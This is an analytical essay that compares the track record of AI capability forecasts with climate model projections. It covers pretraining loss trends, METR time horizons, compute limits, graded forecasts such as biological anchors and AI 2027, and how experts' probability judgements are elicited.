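In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Base models have been trained to predict text, but not yet to act as assistants or reason at length. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Raising e to the power of the loss gives perplexity, which is roughly the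 number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By contrast, scaling laws suggest that if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by less each year, as in the Chinchilla example.

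There are mundane explanations for the break in the trend. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only to a smaller extent. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot easily account for a break in 2026.

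The break counts against the view that pretraining was nearly exhausted by 2025. It also counts against forecasting by extending a trend in a straight line. A forecaster who extended the 2022 to 2025 trend in OpenAI's pretraining losses would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 over the following nine months, while the new slope implies nearly 0.12. Progress was faster than the old trend implied this time, but the next break may go the other way. Such a break makes forecasts of rapid progress more believable, but their dates should have wider ranges.

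However, the trend that broke was between loss and release date. OpenAI's post does not give each model's compute and data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scaling law failed too. If gw is right, the law may have held throughout while OpenAI's spending on pretraining stalled and then jumped. A scaling law supports a projection, but a line drawn through release dates is a forecast because it includes an unstated guess about investment.

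Growth in time horizons has also sped up. If they had kept doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. Three of the series had accelerated: the Epoch index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was a separate trend line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That line rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual series, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

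The fourth series tracks AI systems' scores on unusual machine-learning problems, where each system gets five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

How long the faster rate lasts depends on its cause. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be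 the cause, and progress in Anthropic's did the same a year later. Both companies may have had the same one-off boost, at different times, from training models to reason.

If so, part of the boost will fade, because a company can raise such training from 1% to 50% of its compute budget only once. That shift increases the compute used for such training fiftyfold, on top of the budget's own growth. If METR is right, the boost could keep growing. Both readings fit the same chart, but they lead to quite different forecasts.

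### What the scores stand for

Benchmarks become less informative over time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, compared with about 90% for human experts. Leading models then all scored in the high 80s, so the exam was of little use for comparing them. Questions can also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a test in which researchers hid one of the answer options and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests the questions may have been in its training data.

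METR's tasks reached a similar ceiling, as its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, which spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less.

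The new tasks extend the range of task lengths that can be measured, but timing people on longer tasks takes far more work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Doing the same for year-long tasks, at 2,000 hours each, would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred work-years. Nobody is likely to measure the 2,000-hour threshold this way, so if AI reaches it, people will have to infer that from other evidence.

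The doubling time has proved less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. A factor of 2.3 shifts the date in the table by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the doubling time.

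The time-horizon scale itself may also bias the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025, so this effect may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it does not explain the fast growth since.

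Lewis (2026) takes the complaint further in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a unit of AI capability that represents the same improvement everywhere on its scale. Lewis argues that without one, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no definite meaning. This objection is strong against statements about general ability, but weaker against a forecast whose threshold is in the same units as the data, such as the length of a software task. Whether an AI can do a given year-long project doesn't depend on how anyone draws the axis. The forecaster still has to assume that the curve keeps its shape in those units.

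The gap between test tasks and ordinary work is harder to overcome. Witkin objects that nearly all of METR's tasks have to be scorable by computer, which excludes much work that calls for judgement. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR itself has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole piece of work. Newsroom America reported that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, although they are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

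Using data from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that, after adjustment, AI agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Epoch index would imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A fixed gap of 33 times would delay forecast milestones by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam says the gap is widening, which would mean that the index also overstates how fast horizons are growing.

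OpenAI's figures partly support him. Between March and October, its agents' success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, going from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each month's curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures require extending it well below two hours. If they are roughly right, forecasters can use a slope like METR's to predict when AI will succeed at tasks half the time, but not when it will succeed reliably.

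The curve also flattened between March and October, which suggests that task length now has less to do with whether an agent succeeds. The kind of work clearly matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

### Growth that has to be paid for

Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion now and chips deliver 40% more calculation per dollar each year. Spending must then rise about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4) to sustain that growth. The run would cost about $580 billion after five years and $26 trillion after eight, more than a fifth of the world's current annual economic output.

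Such limits rule out a long extrapolation more clearly than a short one. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI looked at electricity, chip production, data and delays inside the hardware, and judged that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030 if investors were willing to pay for it. The faster line in the table needs less than two more years of growth.

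Better methods can achieve more with a given budget, but the sources of these improvements may also run out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data collections and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by current standards, so the split may differ at full scale. If it holds, progress in pretraining depends heavily on finding or making better text, and no law determines how much of that text remains to be found or made.

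Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that steady emissions are enough to keep the temperature rising, whereas AI progress stays on its measured trend only if its inputs, or the efficiency with which developers use them, multiply every year.

### What a known cause adds

The slope of the warming line can be calculated without drawing a line through the temperatures. By the IPCC's best estimate, each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit adds about 0.45 °C. They emit roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, so carbon dioxide alone should add

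0.45 × 0.042 ≈ 0.019 °C a year

or 0.19 °C a decade. Other greenhouse gases and a decline in cooling pollution explain most of the difference from the observed 0.27. Scientists still argue about how much of the recent acceleration comes from cleaner air, but satellites and air samples give them measurements to argue with.

Forecasters who know what causes a trend can also tell when to stop extending it in a straight line. If emissions halve, warming from carbon dioxide should slow by about half, and if they reach zero, it should roughly stop. Forecasters could not learn this from past temperatures alone. Because they know the cause, climate scientists can use the energy balance described earlier to project warming to 2100, even for emissions paths very different from those of the past. A forecast from a fitted curve depends on the assumption that whatever produced the trend will continue.

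AI forecasters have part of such an account, because compute and data determine loss fairly predictably, and loss gives some information about a model's capabilities. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the curve can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although it leaves out the effect of later training.

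Forecasters can't predict particular abilities from loss. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and nearly three years at the earlier one. A forecaster who knew which rate would hold could predict when loss would reach 0.70, but not which abilities would come with it.

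## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Climate scientists have published projections of future warming since 1970, so many are now old enough to check. AI forecasts go back further, to the 1950s, and most of the early ones were badly wrong. A forecast is a stricter test than a hindcast, in which modellers reproduce past events, because they cannot tune a model to events that haven't happened yet. Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming?* notes that modellers may choose cloud formulas with past temperatures in mind.

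### Seventeen projections of warming

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten projections met this test. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

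A projection can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because its emissions are. Skeptical Science quotes Hausfather's view that emissions "depend on human behaviour, not physical systems", so a climate model deserves no blame for them. In eight of the 17 cases the assumed forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than the real one. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

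implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from an extra 2 watts per square metre, but the actual increase was 1.4 watts and produced 0.7 °C. The projection was 0.3 °C too warm, but the projected and observed values both give 1.85 °C of warming per doubling, so the whole error came from overestimating the forcing.

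On this second test, 14 of the 17 passed. One of the three failures is weak evidence of a flaw in the model's physics. The same model passed with two other scenarios, and the one that failed was a low-emissions scenario in which forcing hardly changed after 2000. The planet keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off, which distorts the ratio.

Removing the errors in forcing made some projections look better and others worse. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. These errors largely cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists,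 called J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection the most accurate of the early ones but described its success as "somewhat fortuitous".

There were also fewer than 17 separate tests, because three of the projections came from one model and two from another, and modellers chose some of the emissions paths to be extreme. Projections pass more easily when the record is short. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, the skill score on the second test could be anything from −0.13 to 0.98. The older projections are stronger evidence because their records are longer, and one from 1981 scored 0.93 over 36 years.

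The 1970s projections are impressive mainly because the modellers predicted warming from physics, with little support from the temperature record. Scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so anyone extending the recent trend would have missed the warming.

### Two famous cases and a recent surprise

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how doubling carbon dioxide would affect a single column of air. In their calculation, the surface warmed by about 2.3 °C, slightly below today's likely range, and the stratosphere cooled. Satellites have since observed the stratosphere cooling while the surface warms. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so the prediction also helped rule out the sun as the cause of the warming. Manabe and Wetherald gave no dates, so their paper is not among the 17, but later modellers used similar calculations to make dated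 projections.

James Hansen of NASA presented projections to a US Senate committee in June 1988, and critics have cited them as a failure ever since. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real one, mostly because he expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group that includes the gases governments restricted to protect the ozone layer. Dividing one by the other gives

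1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

so Hansen's model warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing. That is close enough to count as consistent, given the uncertainty in the observations, but it isn't zero. The model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C, well above the present best estimate of 3 °C, so a bias in that direction is no surprise. Inputs account for roughly half of the famous error.

The heat since 2023 at first seemed to show that projections were too low. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, wrote in *Nature* in March 2024 that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than climate scientists expected, and that they could not fully explain it. 2024 was warmer still. Helge Goessling and colleagues later linked much of the unexplained heat to a shortage of low cloud, which left the planet reflecting less sunlight than in any earlier year of the satellite record.

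Schmidt was describing a failed forecast for a particular year, Lorenz's first kind of prediction. Long-range projections don't forecast individual years, and both 2023 and 2024 fell within the range of runs from the latest models. Those years would be evidence against the projections if the extra warmth persisted. Cleaner air or natural variation could explain the reduced cloud cover, but if it is a response to warming, many models are underestimating future warming.

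### Early AI predictions and what they cost

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

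Funders noticed when early AI forecasts failed. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal funding for it mostly ended. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led Britain to cut AI research to a few universities, and the US defence research agency reduced its support around the same time. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules.

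Not all researchers shared the optimism. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, few expected human-level machines within ten years. People remember Simon's predictions partly because they were bold and had early deadlines.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found in 2016 that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Many of the 95 dates had not yet passed, so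 the study is better evidence of how people pick dates than of how accurate those dates are.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also judge that most earlier AI forecasts did poorly, but point to one exception. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and concluded that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. Simon and Newell had predicted the same event and missed by 29 years. Russell and Norvig had measured ratings to extrapolate, but they were also looking only two years ahead, so we can't tell how much of their improvement over Simon and Newell came from the method.

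### Biological anchors, scored like a climate model

Hausfather's method suits the biological anchors model, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 calculation of when developers would have enough compute for transformative AI. Growth in effective compute corresponds to forcing, and the arrival of transformative AI to warming. The figures below come from Astral Codex Ten, except 2.8, which is the total divided by the algorithmic part.

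| Input | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, in effect predicting the boom in data centres, but did not account for developers training for longer. The measurements are less settled than those of climate forcing. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reran Tom Davidson's extension of the model, put actual growth at a factor of about 12 a year, compared with an assumed factor of about 2.5.

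With the measured inputs, Davidson's version gives a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls this largely a vindication, because correcting two numbers would have produced a forecast that still looks good six years later.

But this is only half of Hausfather's test. He and his colleagues could compare the models' response with the real one because the warming had happened. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet test the part of the model that converts compute into an arrival date. At the measured rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 million in six years, which is roughly half of the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's calculation. The model will pass if AGI arrives around 2030, but an arrival in 2027 or 2045 would mean that the model was wrong as well as the inputs.

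*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute needed for AGI was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That verdict is premature for the same reason. A better objection to the corrected score is that progress in algorithms is much of what an AI forecaster is trying to predict, whereas emissions are outside the physics of a climate model. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a given level of performance requires, so it is partly an output of the forecast. Excusing an error in it is a little like excusing a climate model's errors about clouds, which are part of the physics it simulates.

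Cotra's stated uncertainty did not cover the error either. According to Astral Codex Ten, she gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as today's typical median forecast.

### *AI 2027* against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* usefully gave figures for both inputs and results in the scenario's first year. Its authors scored them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that, overall, AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Compute had grown mostly on schedule, though probably no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. By Hausfather's reasoning, most of the error was therefore in the model, which overestimated what a given amount of compute would achieve.

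The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The 65% figure also depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and an unweighted average of all 15 gives 75%.

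In August 2026 the same group raised the estimate to 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. The group also listed some failed predictions. By then, the story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and leading American companies becoming secure against organized cybercriminals and insiders, but neither had happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

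METR then published its study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that *AI 2027* does not reach until five months later. By November they judged the scenario too slow on this speedup, the quantity most important to its story, although in February they had judged it too fast. The November figure is a single estimate with a wide range, while the February score averaged many predictions.

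The authors' own dates moved about as much. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the project and expected slower progress, observed that three of the authors gradually moved towards its view during 2025, and that two of them moved sharply back in early 2026. Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting to noisy data, since small changes in an exponential trend can shift the forecast dates a lot.

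All these grades come from people assessing their own forecasts. They published their reasoning and graded themselves fairly harshly, but an outside check would be better evidence. The closest thing to an outside check is the *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose maintainer has no connection with the authors and lists the evidence for and against each prediction. It still uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points.

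### What the tournament's forecasters got right

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

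Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
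| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, because better language models drove all of them. If they had been independent, they would have favoured the experts by a factor of about 65. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of less than four.

Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Technology is hard to forecast in both fields, and the physics behind climate projections does not help predict it.

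Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical member of either group did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers did better than the typical member, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extending the trend. Physicists' climate models in 1970 would have beaten both rules.

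### Milestones, up to the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts outside the tournament also missed the olympiad result. In an exchange they completed in early 2022, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best AI score on the MATH test a year ahead. They expected about 13%, but a Google model scored 50%.

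The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently expected it to remain unproved until 2035. Yudkowsky dates that forecast to one week before the proof, in a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If 2035 was their median and they thought the chance was the same each year, they gave a proof within a year about an 8% chance. The proof would then be surprising, but it wouldn't show that their forecast was wrong.

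The newspaper also says that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a date of 2050 a month earlier. Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026) quotes him in Portuguese as saying that perhaps people would make progress by 2050 with AI's help, and then "who knows?", which was more speculation than forecast. Tao was more definite in December 2025, when he told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would solve thousands of conjectures within a few years, a few of them high-profile. That forecast looks good, since Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that by November 2026 AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems in under three months.

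Other forecasts were too high. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* suggested that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year by 2026. A 2026 scorecard on the essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, cites $60 billion as the most generous estimate for that spring.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Forecast of progress was |
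|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion | by 1968 | 1997 | too fast |
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work | by 1985 | not yet | too fast |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | did not happen | too fast |
| Cotra, 2020: growth in effective compute | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year | too slow |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MATH score in 2022 | 13% | 50% | too slow |
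| Tournament, 2022: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | happened | too slow |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI revenue in 2026 | $100 billion a year | at most $60 billion in spring | too fast |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too fast |
| Forecasters in 2026: Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | November 2026 | too slow |

Five of the nine forecasts were too fast and four were too slow, but these are well-known cases, not a random sample. Since 2020, the slow ones have mostly concerned mathematics and written tests, which a computer or an answer key can mark, and the fast ones have mostly concerned products and money. There are exceptions to this pattern. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too fast even though a computer marks the results, and forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies went on to earn.

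Less selective records of past forecasts show more ordinary results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers the same survey and finds that most benchmark forecasts were fairly close, though respondents underestimated AI on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The annual State of AI Report, which an investor publishes, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of 69 predictions, the report's own graders count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions had no stated probabilities, we can't tell how bold they were, or whether 33 hits is a good score.

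Forecasters have also had trouble predicting what AI will be unable to do. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave a probability of about 80% that, by the end of the year, no AI without special training would play Pokémon, or a similar video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours.

### From two years to twenty

An accurate two-year forecast is some evidence of skill, but errors too small to detect over two years may become large over twenty. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI time horizons double every four months and another thinks every five. After two years their predictions differ by a factor of 2.3, which is about as large as the possible error in METR's measurements, so both could claim success. After twenty years they differ by a factor of about 4,000. Hansen's error did not compound in this way, because a model that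 warms 21% too much for a given forcing will be roughly 21% too warm after 30 years and after 100.

Skill at short-range forecasting sometimes carries over to longer ranges. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise gave no advantage at short range. However, both subjects change more slowly than AI.

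The tournament provided a more direct test of the connection. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their level of worry about existential risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither side in the argument over AI catastrophe can cite the scores in its favour. This doesn't rule out that some people have better judgement about the long term, since the questions covered only three years and many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that barely moved.

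When climate scientists check a projection after 30 years, they test the same relation between forcing and temperature that they will use for the next 30. But most checks on AI forecasts so far have tested how fast capability grows while people do most of the research. *AI 2027* predicts dramatic change only once AI takes over that work, and its conclusion also depends on the systems' goals. Even if all its predictions for 2025 had been correct, they would have been consistent with either of its two endings, one of which is a catastrophe.

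Reaching a milestone doesn't settle this either. Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other mathematical result, as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises another possibility, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof brings the two views closer on AI's mathematical ability, but they still disagree as much about everything else.

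Forecasts of catastrophe cannot build a track record in the ordinary sense. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten safe years is about 90%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is about 99%. Ten safe years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. A forecaster who always predicted that humans would survive would also be right every time until extinction happened.

Forecasters can build a record on the steps before a catastrophe, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. The tournament's next large batch of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times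 the probability that superforecasters gave it, whereas if he doesn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been higher by a factor of less than 1.1 (99% against 91%).

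## Expert judgement and probabilities of catastrophe

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against past cases, so the figures in public debate mostly come from asking experts. Climate scientists use expert judgement too, especially for ice sheets and other things their models simulate badly. However, they have rules about when a judgement is good enough to express as a number, whereas researchers who survey AI experts usually ask for a number without applying such rules.

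### Judgement in IPCC reports

IPCC authors have to decide how far to trust their models and how to weigh studies that disagree. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field et al., 2010) contains their current rules for reporting these judgements. Authors can state their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. They can also state a probability, using fixed terms: "virtually certain" means a chance of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

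If scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If scientists know the direction of a change but not its size, authors can add a level of confidence. They should give a probability only if they can estimate one from observations, models or a formal survey of experts. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

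The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, so it suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

Expert judgement can change a projection a good deal. In the IPCC's 2013 report, *Long-term Climate Change* (Collins, Knutti and colleagues, 2013) gave a range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C for warming by late this century on the highest emissions path, compared with 1986–2005. About 90% of the models' results fell in that range, but the chapter rated it only "likely", which can mean a probability as low as 66%. That lower probability was a judgement, not the result of an equation. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, lowering the probability from 90% to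 66% makes the curve about 1.7 times as wide and raises the chance of more than 4.8 °C from 5% to 17%. In 2021 the IPCC instead used observations to make its ranges narrower than the models' own.

More research does not always lead to a more definite statement. Collins and colleagues called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. Eight years later the IPCC gave no probability and had only medium confidence that a collapse would not happen.

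### Asking experts about ice

Climate scientists formally survey experts on some questions. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates from 22 specialists of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100. They used a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, in which experts also give ranges for quantities in their own field whose true values the organizers know. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident and gets little or no weight in the final result.

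With 5 °C of warming, the combined median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. The IPCC considered this evidence in 2021 but did not adopt the probabilities. It said, with low confidence, that a total sea level rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out on a very high emissions path.

Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists in 2009 about five possible tipping events, including the collapse of the Atlantic circulation and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. The scientists could give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. From the lower ends of these ranges, the researchers calculated at least a 16% chance of one or more of the events if global temperature rose 2 to 4 °C above its 2000 level, and at least a 56% chance if it rose more than 4 °C.

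Like the AI numbers, the ice specialists' numbers come from judgement rather than physical law. However, the specialists were asked about ice sheets, which satellites measure, and Bamber's team could test them on closely related facts. AI forecasters can be tested on last year's benchmarks, but there are no known facts about controlling a superintelligence to test them on.

### How wording changes the answers of AI researchers

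*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at six leading venues and made up 15% of those contacted. Most groups responded at similar rates, which slightly eases the concern that those who chose to take part were unrepresentative.

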